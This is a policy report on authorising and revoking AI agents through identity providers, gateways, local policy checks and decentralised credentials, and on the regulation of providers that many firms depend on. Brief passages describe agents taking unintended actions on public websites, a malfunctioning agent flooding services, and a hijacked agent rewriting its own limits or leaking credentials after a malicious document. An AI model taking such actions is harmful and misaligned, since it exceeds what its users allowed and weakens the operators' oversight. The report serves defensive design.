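An identity provider does not receive an agent's individual calls, so a company may want to add a gateway, a program that every request passes through. South recommends an arrangement in which the gateway holds each request, checks with a central policy service whether to allow it, and records both the agent and the person it works for. A gateway can also exchange an agent's token for the stored key that an older tool requires, so developers no longer need copies of the key. However, the gateway is a second central point. It may have access to the content of requests as well as the permissions, and when it fails, all the agents behind it stop.

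Even a gateway checks only whether a rule allows an action. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that shows what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. South gives the example of an agent told to move advertising money to wherever it attracts the most clicks. It might make hundreds of permitted changes in seconds and still waste the budget. A daily limit of €10,000 would cap each day's loss at that amount.

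An agent can also do harm by missing information. South and colleagues imagine an agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's full access but can read only text. It skips a video assessment containing a specialist's spoken comments and suggests a diagnosis from the remaining records. No access rule would have prevented this. They propose that the agent's credentials list what it cannot do, so the portal can refer the video to a person.

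Like agents with stored keys, agents that operate a web browser can escape the identity provider. They click and type as a person would and may work inside their user's own login, and South writes that telling agent and user apart is nearly impossible. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would have such agents sign their web requests, which would let a website recognise the company running the agent, but the signature would not show what the user had allowed the agent to do.

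Public web forms need no login, so better login rules cannot control an agent that uses them. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on public websites, including government ones, during tests and internal use. The company running such an agent has to restrict which sites the agent can reach or what it can send to them.

### Has central control worked?

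No one appears to have independently measured how quickly companies have stopped their agents through an identity provider, or how much harm this prevented. The best evidence comes from suppliers that withdrew credentials for all their customers at once. Microsoft did this with a stolen signing key in 2023, and Salesloft and Salesforce did it with Drift's tokens in 2025. Both cases show that one action can block a route of attack on many organisations. But both were responses to the suppliers' own security failures, and neither involved a customer supervising its agents.

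Nearly all the numbers about companies' control of their agents come from firms that sell identity or security products, or from surveys those firms paid for. Microsoft's count of registered agents and Okta's sales measure adoption, and neither company has published how many agents its customers stopped or how long it took. The surveys on shared keys describe the problem without showing that a central system fixes it. WorkOS, which sells login services, supported South's work on the OpenID Foundation's white paper. The papers by Chan, South and their academic co-authors come from universities and research institutes, but they propose designs and work through imagined cases.

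A company could test in an afternoon how quickly a block at its identity provider cuts off agents' access to its tools. It could connect a few harmless test agents to its real tools, have each one read a test file every minute, block them all at the identity provider and note when the last request succeeded in each tool. If 50 companies published their results, customers could compare how fast different tools cut off access, and might find that some tools don't enforce the block at all.

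### Making the provider responsible

If an identity provider can keep a harmful agent out, the law could hold the provider liable when it fails to do so. Reinier Kraakman set out the general idea, gatekeeper liability, in *Gatekeepers* (1986). It applies to someone who did not commit the wrong but could have prevented it by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who approves false accounts.

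Kraakman gave four conditions for using it:

- Penalties on the wrongdoers themselves do not deter serious misconduct.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
- The gatekeeper can reliably prevent the misconduct, even if wrongdoers would rather go elsewhere.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Identity providers meet these conditions only in part. When a known company's agent causes harm, a court can usually penalise the company, so there is less need to penalise its identity provider. Provider liability would be most needed against anonymous criminals, because direct penalties work worst against them, but providers have the least control over these criminals, who can avoid identity providers altogether.

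The fourth condition is a problem too. Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers who act like bouncers, keeping wrongdoers out, from those who act like chaperones, watching over a continuing relationship. An identity provider is mostly a bouncer. Making it responsible for everything an agent did after admission would push it to inspect customers' activity far more closely than it does now.

Broad liability could make providers turn away too many agents. Suppose a provider earns one cent from approving an agent's access and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having to pay €10,000 for harm the agent causes. The expected cost is ten cents, so the provider would raise its price at least tenfold or refuse the agent, even if the access was worth €50 to the customer. Compliance costs would also favour big providers. A yearly bill of €5 million comes to 25 cents per user for a provider with 20 million users,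 and €50 per user for one with 100,000.

A narrower liability would fit better. It could cover things the provider controls, such as promptly carrying out a customer's revocation, keeping accurate records of grants and acting on credible warnings of a breach. A provider that had to pay for part of the harm done while it was slow to act on a warning, as Okta was in 2023, would have a strong reason to investigate faster, without needing to judge whether each agent's work was sensible.

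### Few providers or common standards

A company gets most of the benefits of central control by managing its own agents from one point, whether or not its competitors use the same provider. If 100 companies used 100 different providers, each could still keep a list of its agents, set limits on them and block 500 of them with one change. The benefits of a central point inside a company are therefore not a reason to concentrate the market.

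Common standards matter because every tool has to work with every provider. Connecting ten providers to 20 tools separately would take 200 integrations, while a shared standard would take 30 implementations, one for each provider and tool. Without a standard, tool developers will support only the one or two most popular providers, which leads to concentration. South found that vendors were developing agent identity systems with limited ability to work together.

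The best argument for large providers is that they can see patterns across many customers. The Storm-0940 attack was easy for a single company to overlook but would have stood out to a provider that could see all the tenants involved. But a provider does not need to serve the whole market to notice such a pattern. If those customers had been split evenly among ten providers, each would have seen about 290 attempts a minute across 225 tenants, which is still an obvious attack. The providers could also have warned one another, though competitors may hesitate to share information about their customers.

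The argument changes when the aim is to control all agents in society, including those whose owners are careless or malicious. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical agent that uses many online services to make recommendations to its user, then malfunctions and floods those services with messages. If one service cancels the agent's token, the agent can carry on elsewhere. The paper proposes an ID that the agent would show to every service, so that several complaints about the same ID would reach the firm running the agent, which could shut it down.

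If a few identity providers dominated the market, an authority could act across society more easily, because it could contact three companies instead of hundreds. But those providers could stop only the agents that use them, and much agent access bypasses identity providers. People can also run agents on their own computers. Chan and colleagues note that no intermediary can monitor those agents, and suggest collecting reports from the people and services the agents deal with. A concentrated market would therefore give an authority the most control over well-run companies, whose agents already have owners and records.

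Encryption on the web shows that a standard can spread without one company running it. Chan and colleagues note in a 2024 paper that HTTPS, which protects the connection between a browser and a website, became normal without central enforcement. Popular browsers did push its adoption by warning people away from sites that lacked it. Banks, telephone companies and large online platforms could exert similar pressure by asking for agent IDs, whoever issued them.

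A common standard can also spread a common weakness. Chan and colleagues give the example of BGP, the system networks use to tell one another where to send internet traffic. It has no built-in way to check whether a network's announcement is true. In 2008 a Pakistani internet company trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. A safer version exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it, partly because each gains little until many others have switched. Agent IDs would need, from the start, a workable way to replace faulty rules.

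IDs that work everywhere would also make people easier to track. If an agent shows the same ID to a shop, a clinic and a political forum, anyone who combines their records can learn a lot about its user. Chan and colleagues (2024) recommend only limited trials for now, and think IDs are most justified where agents make large payments or contact people. A bank could ask for an ID before a large transfer, for example, but a weather service would have no reason to. Chan and colleagues would not lock out agents without IDs, though a service could slow those agents down.

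## Technical ways to depend less on one provider

Most designs that reduce dependence on an identity provider help with one kind of failure, and some make another worse. For example, a second provider can keep agents working through an outage, but it also gives intruders another system they could use to sign permissions. A company therefore has to decide whether it is most worried about a breach, an outage, or capture by the provider or a government.

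### Backups, second providers and emergency accounts

The easiest backup to get is one the provider runs itself. According to Okta, customers can move to a standby copy of its service in another region within an hour of a confirmed regional failure, or within five minutes if they pay for a premium version. The standby is read-only, and full service may take 24 hours to return. Until then, employees can log in, but administrators cannot remove users, change permissions or read the logs, although Okta keeps recording them. The standby may also lack up to an hour of recent changes. If an administrator blocked an agent half an hour before the failure, the agent could regain its access on the standby, and administrators could not block it again there.

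Microsoft's backup system, which keeps existing Entra sessions going, covers staff better than agents. It covers managed identities, the accounts that Azure maintains for software running on its own cloud, but not other service principals. Entra's agent identities are a kind of service principal, and the list of protected accounts does not mention them, so the backup may not cover them. For an agent that works for an employee, the backup works only if the employee has used the same application on the same device in the previous three days. The backup also excludes web applications that request access tokens through OpenID Connect, the login layer built on OAuth. Many AI assistants are probably in that group.

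Because the backup relies on earlier decisions, someone who lost an administrator role just before an outage could keep that access during it. A company can turn this off for an individual access rule, but the people that rule covers then lose the backup. Microsoft runs the backup in its own cloud, so it offers no protection against a price rise or a government order to Microsoft.

Adding a second provider from another company reduces dependence further. Strata Identity sells a product that switches applications from one cloud identity provider to another, or to one on the customer's own premises, when the first fails. Setting this up for agents takes about as much work as changing provider. Administrators then have to block a faulty agent at both providers. If they forget one, the agent can keep getting ID-JAGs from that provider.

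If the tools trust both providers all the time, an intruder who steals either provider's signing key can forge permissions. The company could leave trust in the second provider switched off until an outage, but someone would then have to turn it on in every tool during the outage, using logins that do not depend on the failed provider.

Emergency accounts can supply those logins. Microsoft advises customers to keep at least two in Entra, with permanent top-level rights and an exemption from access rules that could block them. The company should store their credentials in fireproof safes in separate places, set an alert for every use and test them at least every 90 days. These accounts help when administrators have locked themselves out, but not while Entra is down. A company also needs emergency accounts inside its most important tools, such as the payment system, so that it can cancel an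 agent's tokens there. The alerts and tests matter because all these accounts are powerful and ordinary rules do not restrain them.

### Checking permissions locally

A tool can also check permissions against rules that the company stores nearby. Open Policy Agent is free software that does this. Its *Bundles* documentation describes how each copy downloads a signed package of rules from the company's server. In the example settings, each copy checks for changes every 10 to 20 seconds. It can save the latest package to disk and restart from it if the server is unreachable.

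While a copy stays connected, a new rule that blocks an agent takes effect in well under a minute, much sooner than a one-hour token would expire. A copy that loses its connection keeps applying the old rules until it reconnects. The agentkernel software, which runs coding agents in isolated virtual machines, also stores signed rules for use while disconnected, but lets the operator choose to fail closed instead. The trade-off between working through an outage and revoking access quickly remains, but the company now decides it instead of the provider.

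Companies already use local checks for agents. CodiLime, an engineering firm, chose Open Policy Agent when it connected agents to live network equipment through MCP, because MCP does not enforce permissions on the equipment. AWS offers a hosted equivalent, in which a gateway compares each tool call with rules written in Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language. AWSInsider's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy Reaches General Availability* (2026) dates the service's full release to March. The gateway runs in Amazon's cloud, so a customer replaces some dependence on an identity provider with dependence on Amazon, though it could reuse the rules elsewhere.

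Simple rules cannot express every limit on an agent. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) explains that Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it handles tasks with many steps poorly. For example, a rule that an agent may email outsiders unless it has opened a payroll file requires a record of the agent's earlier actions. If several tools need that record, the company has to keep it somewhere they can all reach, which creates another shared dependency.

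Researchers disagree about how close to the agent the authorisation check should run. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes a mode in which the agent and the check run on one machine, often in one process, and claims that this weakens none of its guarantees. *aiAuthZ* (2026) treats the agent's machine as untrusted and keeps the rules and keys on another, so that a hijacked agent cannot rewrite its own limits. A separate machine is safer for any agent that can run commands or edit files, and the company can still own that machine and stay independent of the provider.

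Local rules also limit the damage from a breach. If the issue tracker lets agents read but never delete, an intruder who forges an ID-JAG cannot delete anything through it. But if the rules depend on who the agent works for, the intruder can name someone with wide permissions. Local checks remove only part of the dependence because the tool still relies on the identity provider to identify who is asking.

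### Making stolen credentials useless

Unlike a bearer token, a holder-bound token works only with a secret key that stays with the program that received it. OAuth's two standard ways to do this are mutual TLS, which ties the token to the certificate the program uses for its encrypted connection, and DPoP, in which the program signs a fresh proof for every request.

*NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) builds a version for agents that pay for online services. The credential contains the agent's public key, and the agent signs the address, time and contents of each request. The service's checks took 0.055 milliseconds per request in total, so ten million requests would need about nine minutes of computing. The main work is therefore changing the tools and protecting the keys. If a service skips the signature check, anyone who copies the credential can use it, as with a bearer token.

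Holder-bound tokens would probably have protected the Okta customers whose sessions intruders hijacked in 2023, because a recording of browser traffic would have contained the tokens but not the keys. At Salesloft, they would have helped only if the intruders could not also reach the keys. They would not have helped after the theft of Microsoft's signing key, because the thieves could have issued themselves new tokens tied to their own key.

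Another approach is to have a separate custodian hold the credentials, so that an agent tricked by a malicious document has no password to reveal. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys such designs. In one, called SUDP, the user approves a precisely described operation and the custodian carries out only that operation. But a custodian that served many companies would be as attractive a target as Salesloft's store of tokens.

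Providers can protect their signing keys with hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign data without releasing the key. Virtualization Review reports that Microsoft moved Entra's signing keys into such devices after the 2023 theft. Because Entra runs worldwide, Microsoft has to keep each key in many devices and update them all. An intruder can no longer copy the key, but one who controls a system authorised to request signatures may still be able to forge tokens for as long as that access lasts.

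Splitting the key among several organisations would protect against that too. In a threshold signature scheme, each organisation holds a share of the key, and a set number of them must cooperate to sign. The table compares this with simpler arrangements, assuming that each provider is down 0.1% of the time, that an intruder has a 1% chance each year of gaining control of its signing, and that these events are independent.

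| Who must sign | Time a year when nobody can get a signature | Yearly chance that an intruder can forge one |
|---|---|---|
| The only provider | Almost 9 hours | 1% |
| Either of two providers | 32 seconds | 2% |
| Both of two providers | 17.5 hours | 0.01% |
| Any two of three providers | About 1.5 minutes | 0.03% |

Letting either of two providers sign alone nearly eliminates outages but doubles the risk of forgery, while requiring both to sign has the opposite effect. Requiring signatures from any two of three providers makes both outages and forgery less likely than relying on one. If the three were in different countries, no one government could block an agent or forge its permissions by ordering a single provider to act.

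The gains from splitting a signing key among three providers depend on each provider checking requests for itself. If two of them sign whatever the third sends, an intruder needs to control only the third. A company using this arrangement would also have to pay three suppliers and keep three sets of rules consistent, and a block would work only once two of the three had applied it. Cryptocurrency firms use split keys to protect their holdings, but it is unclear whether any identity provider signs agents' tokens this way.

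### Self-hosted providers and federation

An organisation that runs its own identity provider holds its own signing keys, sets its own prices and cannot lose its logins because of an order to a foreign supplier. The leading candidate for agents is Keycloak, an open-source program. In *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*, Tabata and Obuchi (2026), who both work at Hitachi, describe their work on adding ID-JAGs to it, partly so that companies could avoid lock-in. MCP's official developer kits already use Keycloak in their authorisation examples, but its support for ID-JAGs is still experimental.

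The software is free, but keeping one person on duty at all hours to run it takes about five employees, allowing for holidays. At €80,000 each, they would cost €400,000 a year, as much as Microsoft's Agent 365 for about 2,600 staff. A company with engineers already on call would pay less, and several hospitals or councils could share one installation. Whoever runs the software also has to install security updates quickly, whereas Microsoft fixed the 2025 token flaw for every Entra customer.

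Self-hosting also leaves some dependence in place. An organisation that runs Keycloak on an American company's cloud is still exposed to US orders to that company. If it keeps its email with Microsoft, its agents still need Entra tokens to read that email. Putting a self-hosted provider in front of Entra can reduce reliability, because Microsoft warns that users may be unable to log in to Entra when their organisation's provider fails.

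In a federation, many organisations run their own providers and accept one another's signed statements under common rules. Universities have long let visitors log in to campus services through their home institutions. The ID-JAG standard allows the same arrangement for agents, since a tool can trust a different provider for each customer. A stolen key then exposes one organisation, if the tool accepts each provider's signature only for that provider's own users. Microsoft's 2025 flaw came from a missing check of this kind between tenants.

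If every customer used a different identity provider, a tool with 1,000 customers would have to keep track of 1,000 providers' keys. Federations usually handle this with a shared, signed list of members. The list's operator could exclude a member, which gives it some of the power a large provider has. But the operator does not see individual logins, and tools can use a saved copy of the list when the operator is offline.

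A federated market can still become concentrated. Email is federated, yet Google and Microsoft run much of it, probably because most organisations would rather pay someone else to run their email. The same could happen with agent logins.

### Agents that carry their own identity

Decentralised identifiers remove the identity provider from the exchange between an agent and a service. The owner creates an identifier by generating a pair of cryptographic keys and publishing the public key where others can look it up. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of that identifier, such as which company an agent belongs to or which tools it can use. The agent keeps its credentials and shows them when a service asks.

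In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a trial version of Ethereum, a public blockchain that no single company runs. To check another agent, an agent sends it a random number, which the other signs and returns with its credentials. The first agent looks up the second's public key, checks the signature, and confirms that the credentials have not expired and come from issuers on its own trusted list. It then tests whether the other agent is working properly, for example by asking it to summarise a text and run a calculation. The two can also compare digital fingerprints of their conversation to check that neither has lost part of it.

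Registering an identifier took 15.37 seconds on average over 100 attempts, and would have cost $0.88 at typical prices on the main Ethereum network. A full check took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or 50 pairs were checking at once. Most of that time was spent waiting for the blockchain and for a language model hosted by an outside company. An agent that made 500 new connections a day would spend almost two hours on checks. The test suggests that the design can handle simultaneous requests, but it covered at most 50 pairs, and the design is meant for millions of agents.

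The security proof also assumes that credential issuers work correctly. An intruder who took over a trusted issuer could vouch for fake agents, much as an intruder at an identity provider can now.

NostrAgent uses relays instead of a blockchain. Relays are servers that store and forward signed messages but cannot forge them. The operator of a weather-forecasting agent could publish a message letting the agent make read-only queries for a day, and the agent could then give a helper a narrower permission. A service that receives a query checks the whole chain of signatures itself, without contacting the operator or an authorisation server. Larsen and Moghaddam's prototype checked a four-step chain in 0.062 milliseconds.

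The prototype can fail to narrow permissions because an empty list of resources in a delegation means "no restriction". An agent limited to one folder could pass on a permission that lists no folders, and its helper could then name a different folder for a third agent. Larsen and Moghaddam point this out and advise operators to list the resources at every step. The list of permitted actions has the same weakness. Only the list of capabilities, the kinds of work an agent may do (such as weather forecasting), can never widen along the chain, because it must not be empty at any step.

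### Revocation and accountability without a central provider

An operator withdraws a NostrAgent permission by publishing a replacement message that marks the permission as revoked, which also cancels everything delegated from it. In 90 test runs, the message reached all three relays in a median of 337 milliseconds, but the relays ran on the researchers' own test system. In a separate trial on the public internet, two of five relays were unreachable. Relays never copy messages to one another, so a service that reads only from a relay the operator failed to reach will keep accepting the old permission.

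A service also has to check the relays for the replacement message. Checking every time lets it see a revocation, but it then stops working whenever the relays do. It can work through an outage by using a saved copy, but it will miss the revocation. Companies that use an identity provider face the same tradeoff with token lifetimes.

Revoking a stolen key takes longer than revoking a single permission. The operator commits to a replacement key in advance, so a thief cannot take over the identity. But by default, services accept the old key for another hour while the change spreads, so revocation is no faster than with one-hour tokens. During that hour, the thief could send conflicting messages to different relays, and nobody could detect it. A rival design called KERI uses witness servers to detect such conflicts, but it needs more infrastructure.

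AgentDID's verifiers check when a credential expires, but Xu and colleagues describe no way for an issuer to withdraw one early. The agent's owner could remove its key from the blockchain record, but this would probably take at least as long as registration. The prototype also saves recent lookups, which could delay the change further.

Revocation can also go too far. If a sales agent and a support agent both use the same translation agent, revoking the sales agent should not stop translation for support. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that revokes one link in a chain of delegation but leaves a shared agent working as long as another valid chain leads to it. This requires an up-to-date record of who has delegated what to whom, which an identity provider could keep more easily than a scattered group of agents could.

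Accountability is the larger difficulty. A decentralised identifier shows that the same key signed two messages, but it doesn't identify a person or company that a court could hold liable. In AgentDID, issuers confirm who controls an agent, for example from a trusted registry. If most services come to trust the same few issuers, those issuers will hold much of the power that identity providers hold now.

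NostrAgent lets agents vouch for one another instead of relying on one provider, and charges a small fee for each identity to discourage fakes. In one simulation, five fake identities reached a trust score of 0.48 out of 1 for a total of 5,000 satoshis (0.00005 bitcoin). That cost is too low to deter anyone trying to steal a large payment.

These endorsements are public, so anyone can work out which agents deal with one another. Larsen and Moghaddam rate the remaining risk of disclosure at 4 out of 5. NostrAgent would therefore make it hard for a government to cut an agent off, but the government could easily watch the agent's connections without serving a legal demand on anyone. An identity provider's log is private until someone steals it or obtains a legal order.

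Neither prototype is ready to replace a company's identity provider. SpruceID, which sells verifiable credential technology, has asked the US standards agency NIST to build a demonstration that compares credentials carried by agents with ordinary OAuth delegation, including on security and running costs. This would be more informative than laboratory timings, especially if it tested how each approach handles an outage, a stolen key and an urgent revocation.

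### The designs compared

The table shows how each design would change the position of a company that now relies on one commercial identity provider.

| Design | Breach | Outage | Commercial capture | State capture | Revocation speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own backup | No help | Helps, but may not cover agents | No help | No help | Okta's standby allows no changes, possibly for 24 hours |
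| Second provider | Worse if tools trust both | Helps greatly | Makes leaving easier | Helps if under another government | As now, but administrators must act at both |
| Emergency accounts | Help regain control, but add a target | Help if held in the tools | No help | No help | Faster if held in the tools |
| Local permission checks | Limit what forged permissions can do | Help until tokens expire | Help a little if rules are portable | Little help | Under a minute while connected |
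| Holder-bound tokens | Stop use of copied tokens, not forged ones | No help | No help | No help | Unchanged |
| Signing keys in hardware | Stop copying of the key | No help | No help | No help | Unchanged |
| Split key, any two of three sign | Helps greatly | Helps greatly | Helps | Helps greatly if in three countries | As now, once two of the three block the agent |
| Self-hosted provider | Removes the shared target, but the company must secure it | Avoids shared outages, but depends on the company's staff | Helps greatly | Helps if on the company's own servers | Depends on token lifetime, as now |
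| Federation | Limits a breach to one organisation | Limits an outage to one organisation | Helps while members stay independent | Helps where members run their own providers | Depends on token lifetime, as now |
| Decentralised identifiers | Remove the shared signing key, but issuers are targets | Help if services use saved records | Help unless a few issuers dominate | Hard to cut off, but public records aid surveillance | NostrAgent: under a second in tests, up to an hour for a stolen key; AgentDID: at expiry, unless the owner removes the key |

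## How public rules treat providers that many depend on

Governments can respond to concentration by breaking it up, or by accepting it and supervising the few firms that everyone depends on. Financial regulators have long experience of supervision. The EU and Britain now also supervise some of the technology companies that banks rely on, including Microsoft. Their rules cover some of the systems that authorise AI agents, although lawmakers did not design the rules for agents.

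### Clearing houses

A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of electricity. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks settled most of these contracts directly with one another, so one bank's collapse could leave many others unpaid. A clearing house stands between the two sides and owes each what the other would have owed, so a bank relies only on the clearing house for payment.

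In September 2009 the G20 governments agreed that all standardised derivatives should go through clearing houses by the end of 2012, and that other trades should face higher capital requirements. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, includes the wording in its progress report *OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2012). *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that the cleared share of interest rate derivatives rose, as intended, from about a fifth in 2009 to almost two thirds. It also describes clearing as very concentrated, with a single clearing house handling some of the smaller types of contract.

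Concentrating contracts in one clearing house saves banks money. Suppose a bank stands to lose €100 million on one contract and gain €90 million on another. A clearing house that holds both can set one against the other and ask for collateral on the €10 million difference. Two clearing houses holding one contract each cannot do this, so the bank has to tie up more collateral.

In return for their position, clearing houses have to prepare for a member's failure. They first use that member's collateral and its contribution to a shared fund, then some of their own capital, and then the other members' contributions. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, its London clearing house closed 66,390 interest rate trades with a face value of $9 trillion and used only about a third of Lehman's collateral. In 2018, a Norwegian trader's bet on electricity prices cost Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden €114 million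 more than his collateral covered. Nasdaq put in €7 million, and the other members paid the remaining €107 million.

The 2009 policy also made the failure of a clearing house more dangerous, as the FSB's *Financial Resources and Tools for Central Counterparty Resolution* (2024) acknowledges. If one fails, a public authority should be able to take it over and keep its essential functions running without using taxpayers' money, a process that regulators call resolution. The FSB issued guidance on this in 2017 but did not set a standard for the money that authorities would need until 2024, more than 11 years after the deadline for moving trades into clearing houses. According to PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report*, 14 clearing houses are now systemically important in more than one jurisdiction.

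If regulators, auditors or insurers tell companies to stop using stored keys, they will steer many agents towards a few identity providers, much as the G20 steered trades towards clearing houses. They should set rules for those providers at the same time, to avoid a similar delay. The idea of resolution also applies to identity providers. If one went bankrupt, somebody would have to keep its logins running while its customers moved to another provider.

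The financial safeguards used for clearing houses carry over less well to identity providers. A clearing house usually fails for lack of money, which collateral and capital can supply. Capital cannot invalidate a forged token or restart a login service that keeps crashing, so an identity provider needs separate keys and spare systems more than reserves. A clearing house can also calculate each day how much a member might lose and ask for more collateral, but nobody has a comparable figure for the damage an agent might do.

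The economic case for concentration is also weaker for identity providers than for clearing houses. Banks must share a clearing house to save collateral, but a company can supervise its agents centrally whichever provider its competitors use.

### The EU's rules for banks' suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial businesses. Under DORA, a bank must keep a register of its technology contracts. Before it signs one for an important service, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. For such a service, it also needs a tested exit plan and a contract that obliges the supplier to continue the service while the bank moves elsewhere.

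DORA covers digital services that a supplier provides through computer systems on an ongoing basis, which is broad enough to include logins and agent authorisation. The strictest duties apply when a service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. An identity provider that authorises a bank's payment agents would probably be supporting such a function, but one that only lets an agent book meeting rooms would not.

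DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities, designate some suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets numerical tests, all of which a supplier must pass:

- It supports important functions at 10% or more of the firms in one category, such as banks, and those firms hold at least 10% of the category's assets.
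- Its customers include systemically important institutions, for example one bank of global importance or three of national importance, as well as comparable firms outside banking.
- At least 10% of the firms in one category have no alternative supplier with enough capacity, or would find it highly difficult to move.

The authorities then judge how much harm an interruption would cause and how far the supplier's customers depend on one another. The supplier has six weeks to respond. Because the tests are based on each supplier's share of firms, a supplier that served 9% of the firms in every category would never qualify, even if all of them used it for payments.

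The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and IBM, but not Okta or Ping Identity. Those two may have too few financial customers, or the authorities may consider them replaceable. A supplier can also ask to join the list. Since DORA assesses a corporate group's services as a whole, Microsoft's designation should cover Entra wherever financial firms rely on it for important work. EU supervisors therefore oversee Microsoft but not Okta, although these are the two best-known identity providers and a bank's agents could depend on either.

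The authorities chose these companies using the firms' registers, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), published by ESMA, the securities authority. The registers are poorly suited to finding dependence on login providers because the official reporting form, also on EUR-Lex, lists 19 types of service and none of them is identity. A bank might file its login service under security management or software as a service. Supervisors can still count the contracts that name Okta, but a contract with Microsoft might be for email, cloud computing or Entra. Adding a twentieth category for identity would take little work and would give supervisors the market shares that nobody has published, at least for finance.

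Each designated supplier has a lead supervisor, who can demand documents, summon its representatives and inspect its premises. A supplier that refuses faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months.

The lead supervisor can also recommend changes, including to contract terms that might create "single points of failure", but it cannot use the daily penalties to enforce these recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not, and the supervisor can publicly name a supplier whose explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. Such an order is hard to impose when the supplier is an identity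 provider, because the firms' own staff and agents would no longer be able to log in. The authorities must therefore give firms time to use their exit plans.

EU supervisors can inspect a supplier's site outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authority does not object, so the US could block an inspection of Microsoft's headquarters.

It is too early to judge the scheme. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025, about a third of which crossed borders. Almost a third began with failures at other companies, including technology suppliers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Two thirds caused little or no disruption for clients. Financial firms file the incident reports, so one supplier's outage may account for many of them. PwC Legal's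 *EU supervisors 2025 annual reports* (2026) found in July that supervisors had not yet taken any enforcement action against a designated supplier.

### Britain's shorter list

Britain's rules for "critical third parties" took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no company until 13 July 2026, when the first four designations began. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the four as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which are also on the EU's list. The Treasury has promised to keep its list to "only a small number" of suppliers, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026), so the identity provider Okta may stay off it for some time.

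The UK Treasury usually designates a supplier as critical on the recommendation of the Bank of England, its banking regulator (the Prudential Regulation Authority) and the Financial Conduct Authority. It can also do so without a recommendation, as the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* explains. The three regulators then jointly supervise the supplier, which must manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. It must also submit a yearly self-assessment, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

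This oversight covers only the resilience of services to British financial firms. It therefore does not help a hospital that depends on Entra, and it leaves bundling and prices to the competition regulator.

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 came four months after Britain began supervising the company and almost a year after the EU designated it. It would be unfair to blame the new regulators for a Windows defect that Microsoft had already released in July. But they could reasonably check whether Microsoft kept banks properly informed, since its public explanation changed several times during the outage.

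Parliament's Treasury Committee had wanted a longer list. In January it called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). After the July announcement its chair, Meg Hillier, suggested the government might eventually need to designate specific AI firms. If regulators focus on model developers, they may overlook identity providers, which are harder to replace.

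From 18 March 2027, new rules will require British financial firms to report operational incidents and their use of outside suppliers, which should help regulators find suppliers to designate as critical. The UK government has also proposed a cyber security bill that would let regulators designate critical suppliers outside finance, inspect them and fine them. The suppliers could appeal to a tribunal. After the outage, MPs described problems at hospitals and pharmacies, and the bill would suit those problems better than the financial rules do.

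### Policy on agents

The main US policy work on agents' permissions comes from the standards agency NIST, which published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on 5 February 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper's questions include whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, how to issue and revoke its credentials, and how to trace its actions back to the person who authorised them.

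These questions all concern a single organisation and its own agents. The summary does not cover what happens when thousands of organisations depend on the same identity provider. The omission is understandable, because the paper proposes a practical demonstration using existing standards such as OAuth, and laboratories do not normally study market structure.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a talk Ryan Galluzzo was due to give on 10 November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Galluzzo leads NIST's digital identity programme and is one of the paper's four authors. NIST has used the responses to shape the demonstration project it is planning.

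The project could still address dependence. NIST intends to use commercial products and publish a guide to what it builds. If the laboratory used only one identity provider, companies that followed the guide might choose the same one. NIST could instead move a working agent from one provider to another during the project, record what broke, and switch off the first provider to see which tools stopped working.

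The US AI Agent Standards Initiative, a separate NIST programme, promotes common protocols for agents and research into agent security. Common protocols make it easier to change provider but, as with email, they do not limit how many companies depend on a single provider.

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on organisations that develop or use AI systems, so an identity provider does not take on those duties merely because agents log in through it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) does more to address this kind of dependence, but only for financial firms.

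### Reporting failures

A reporting rule would mainly address breaches, by requiring an identity provider to tell each affected customer, within a fixed time, which credentials intruders might have taken and which agents held them. DORA already lets supervisors assess how promptly a designated supplier reports serious incidents to its financial customers. A stricter rule would have helped Salesloft's customers in 2025, when the company's first notice did not mention the stolen tokens.

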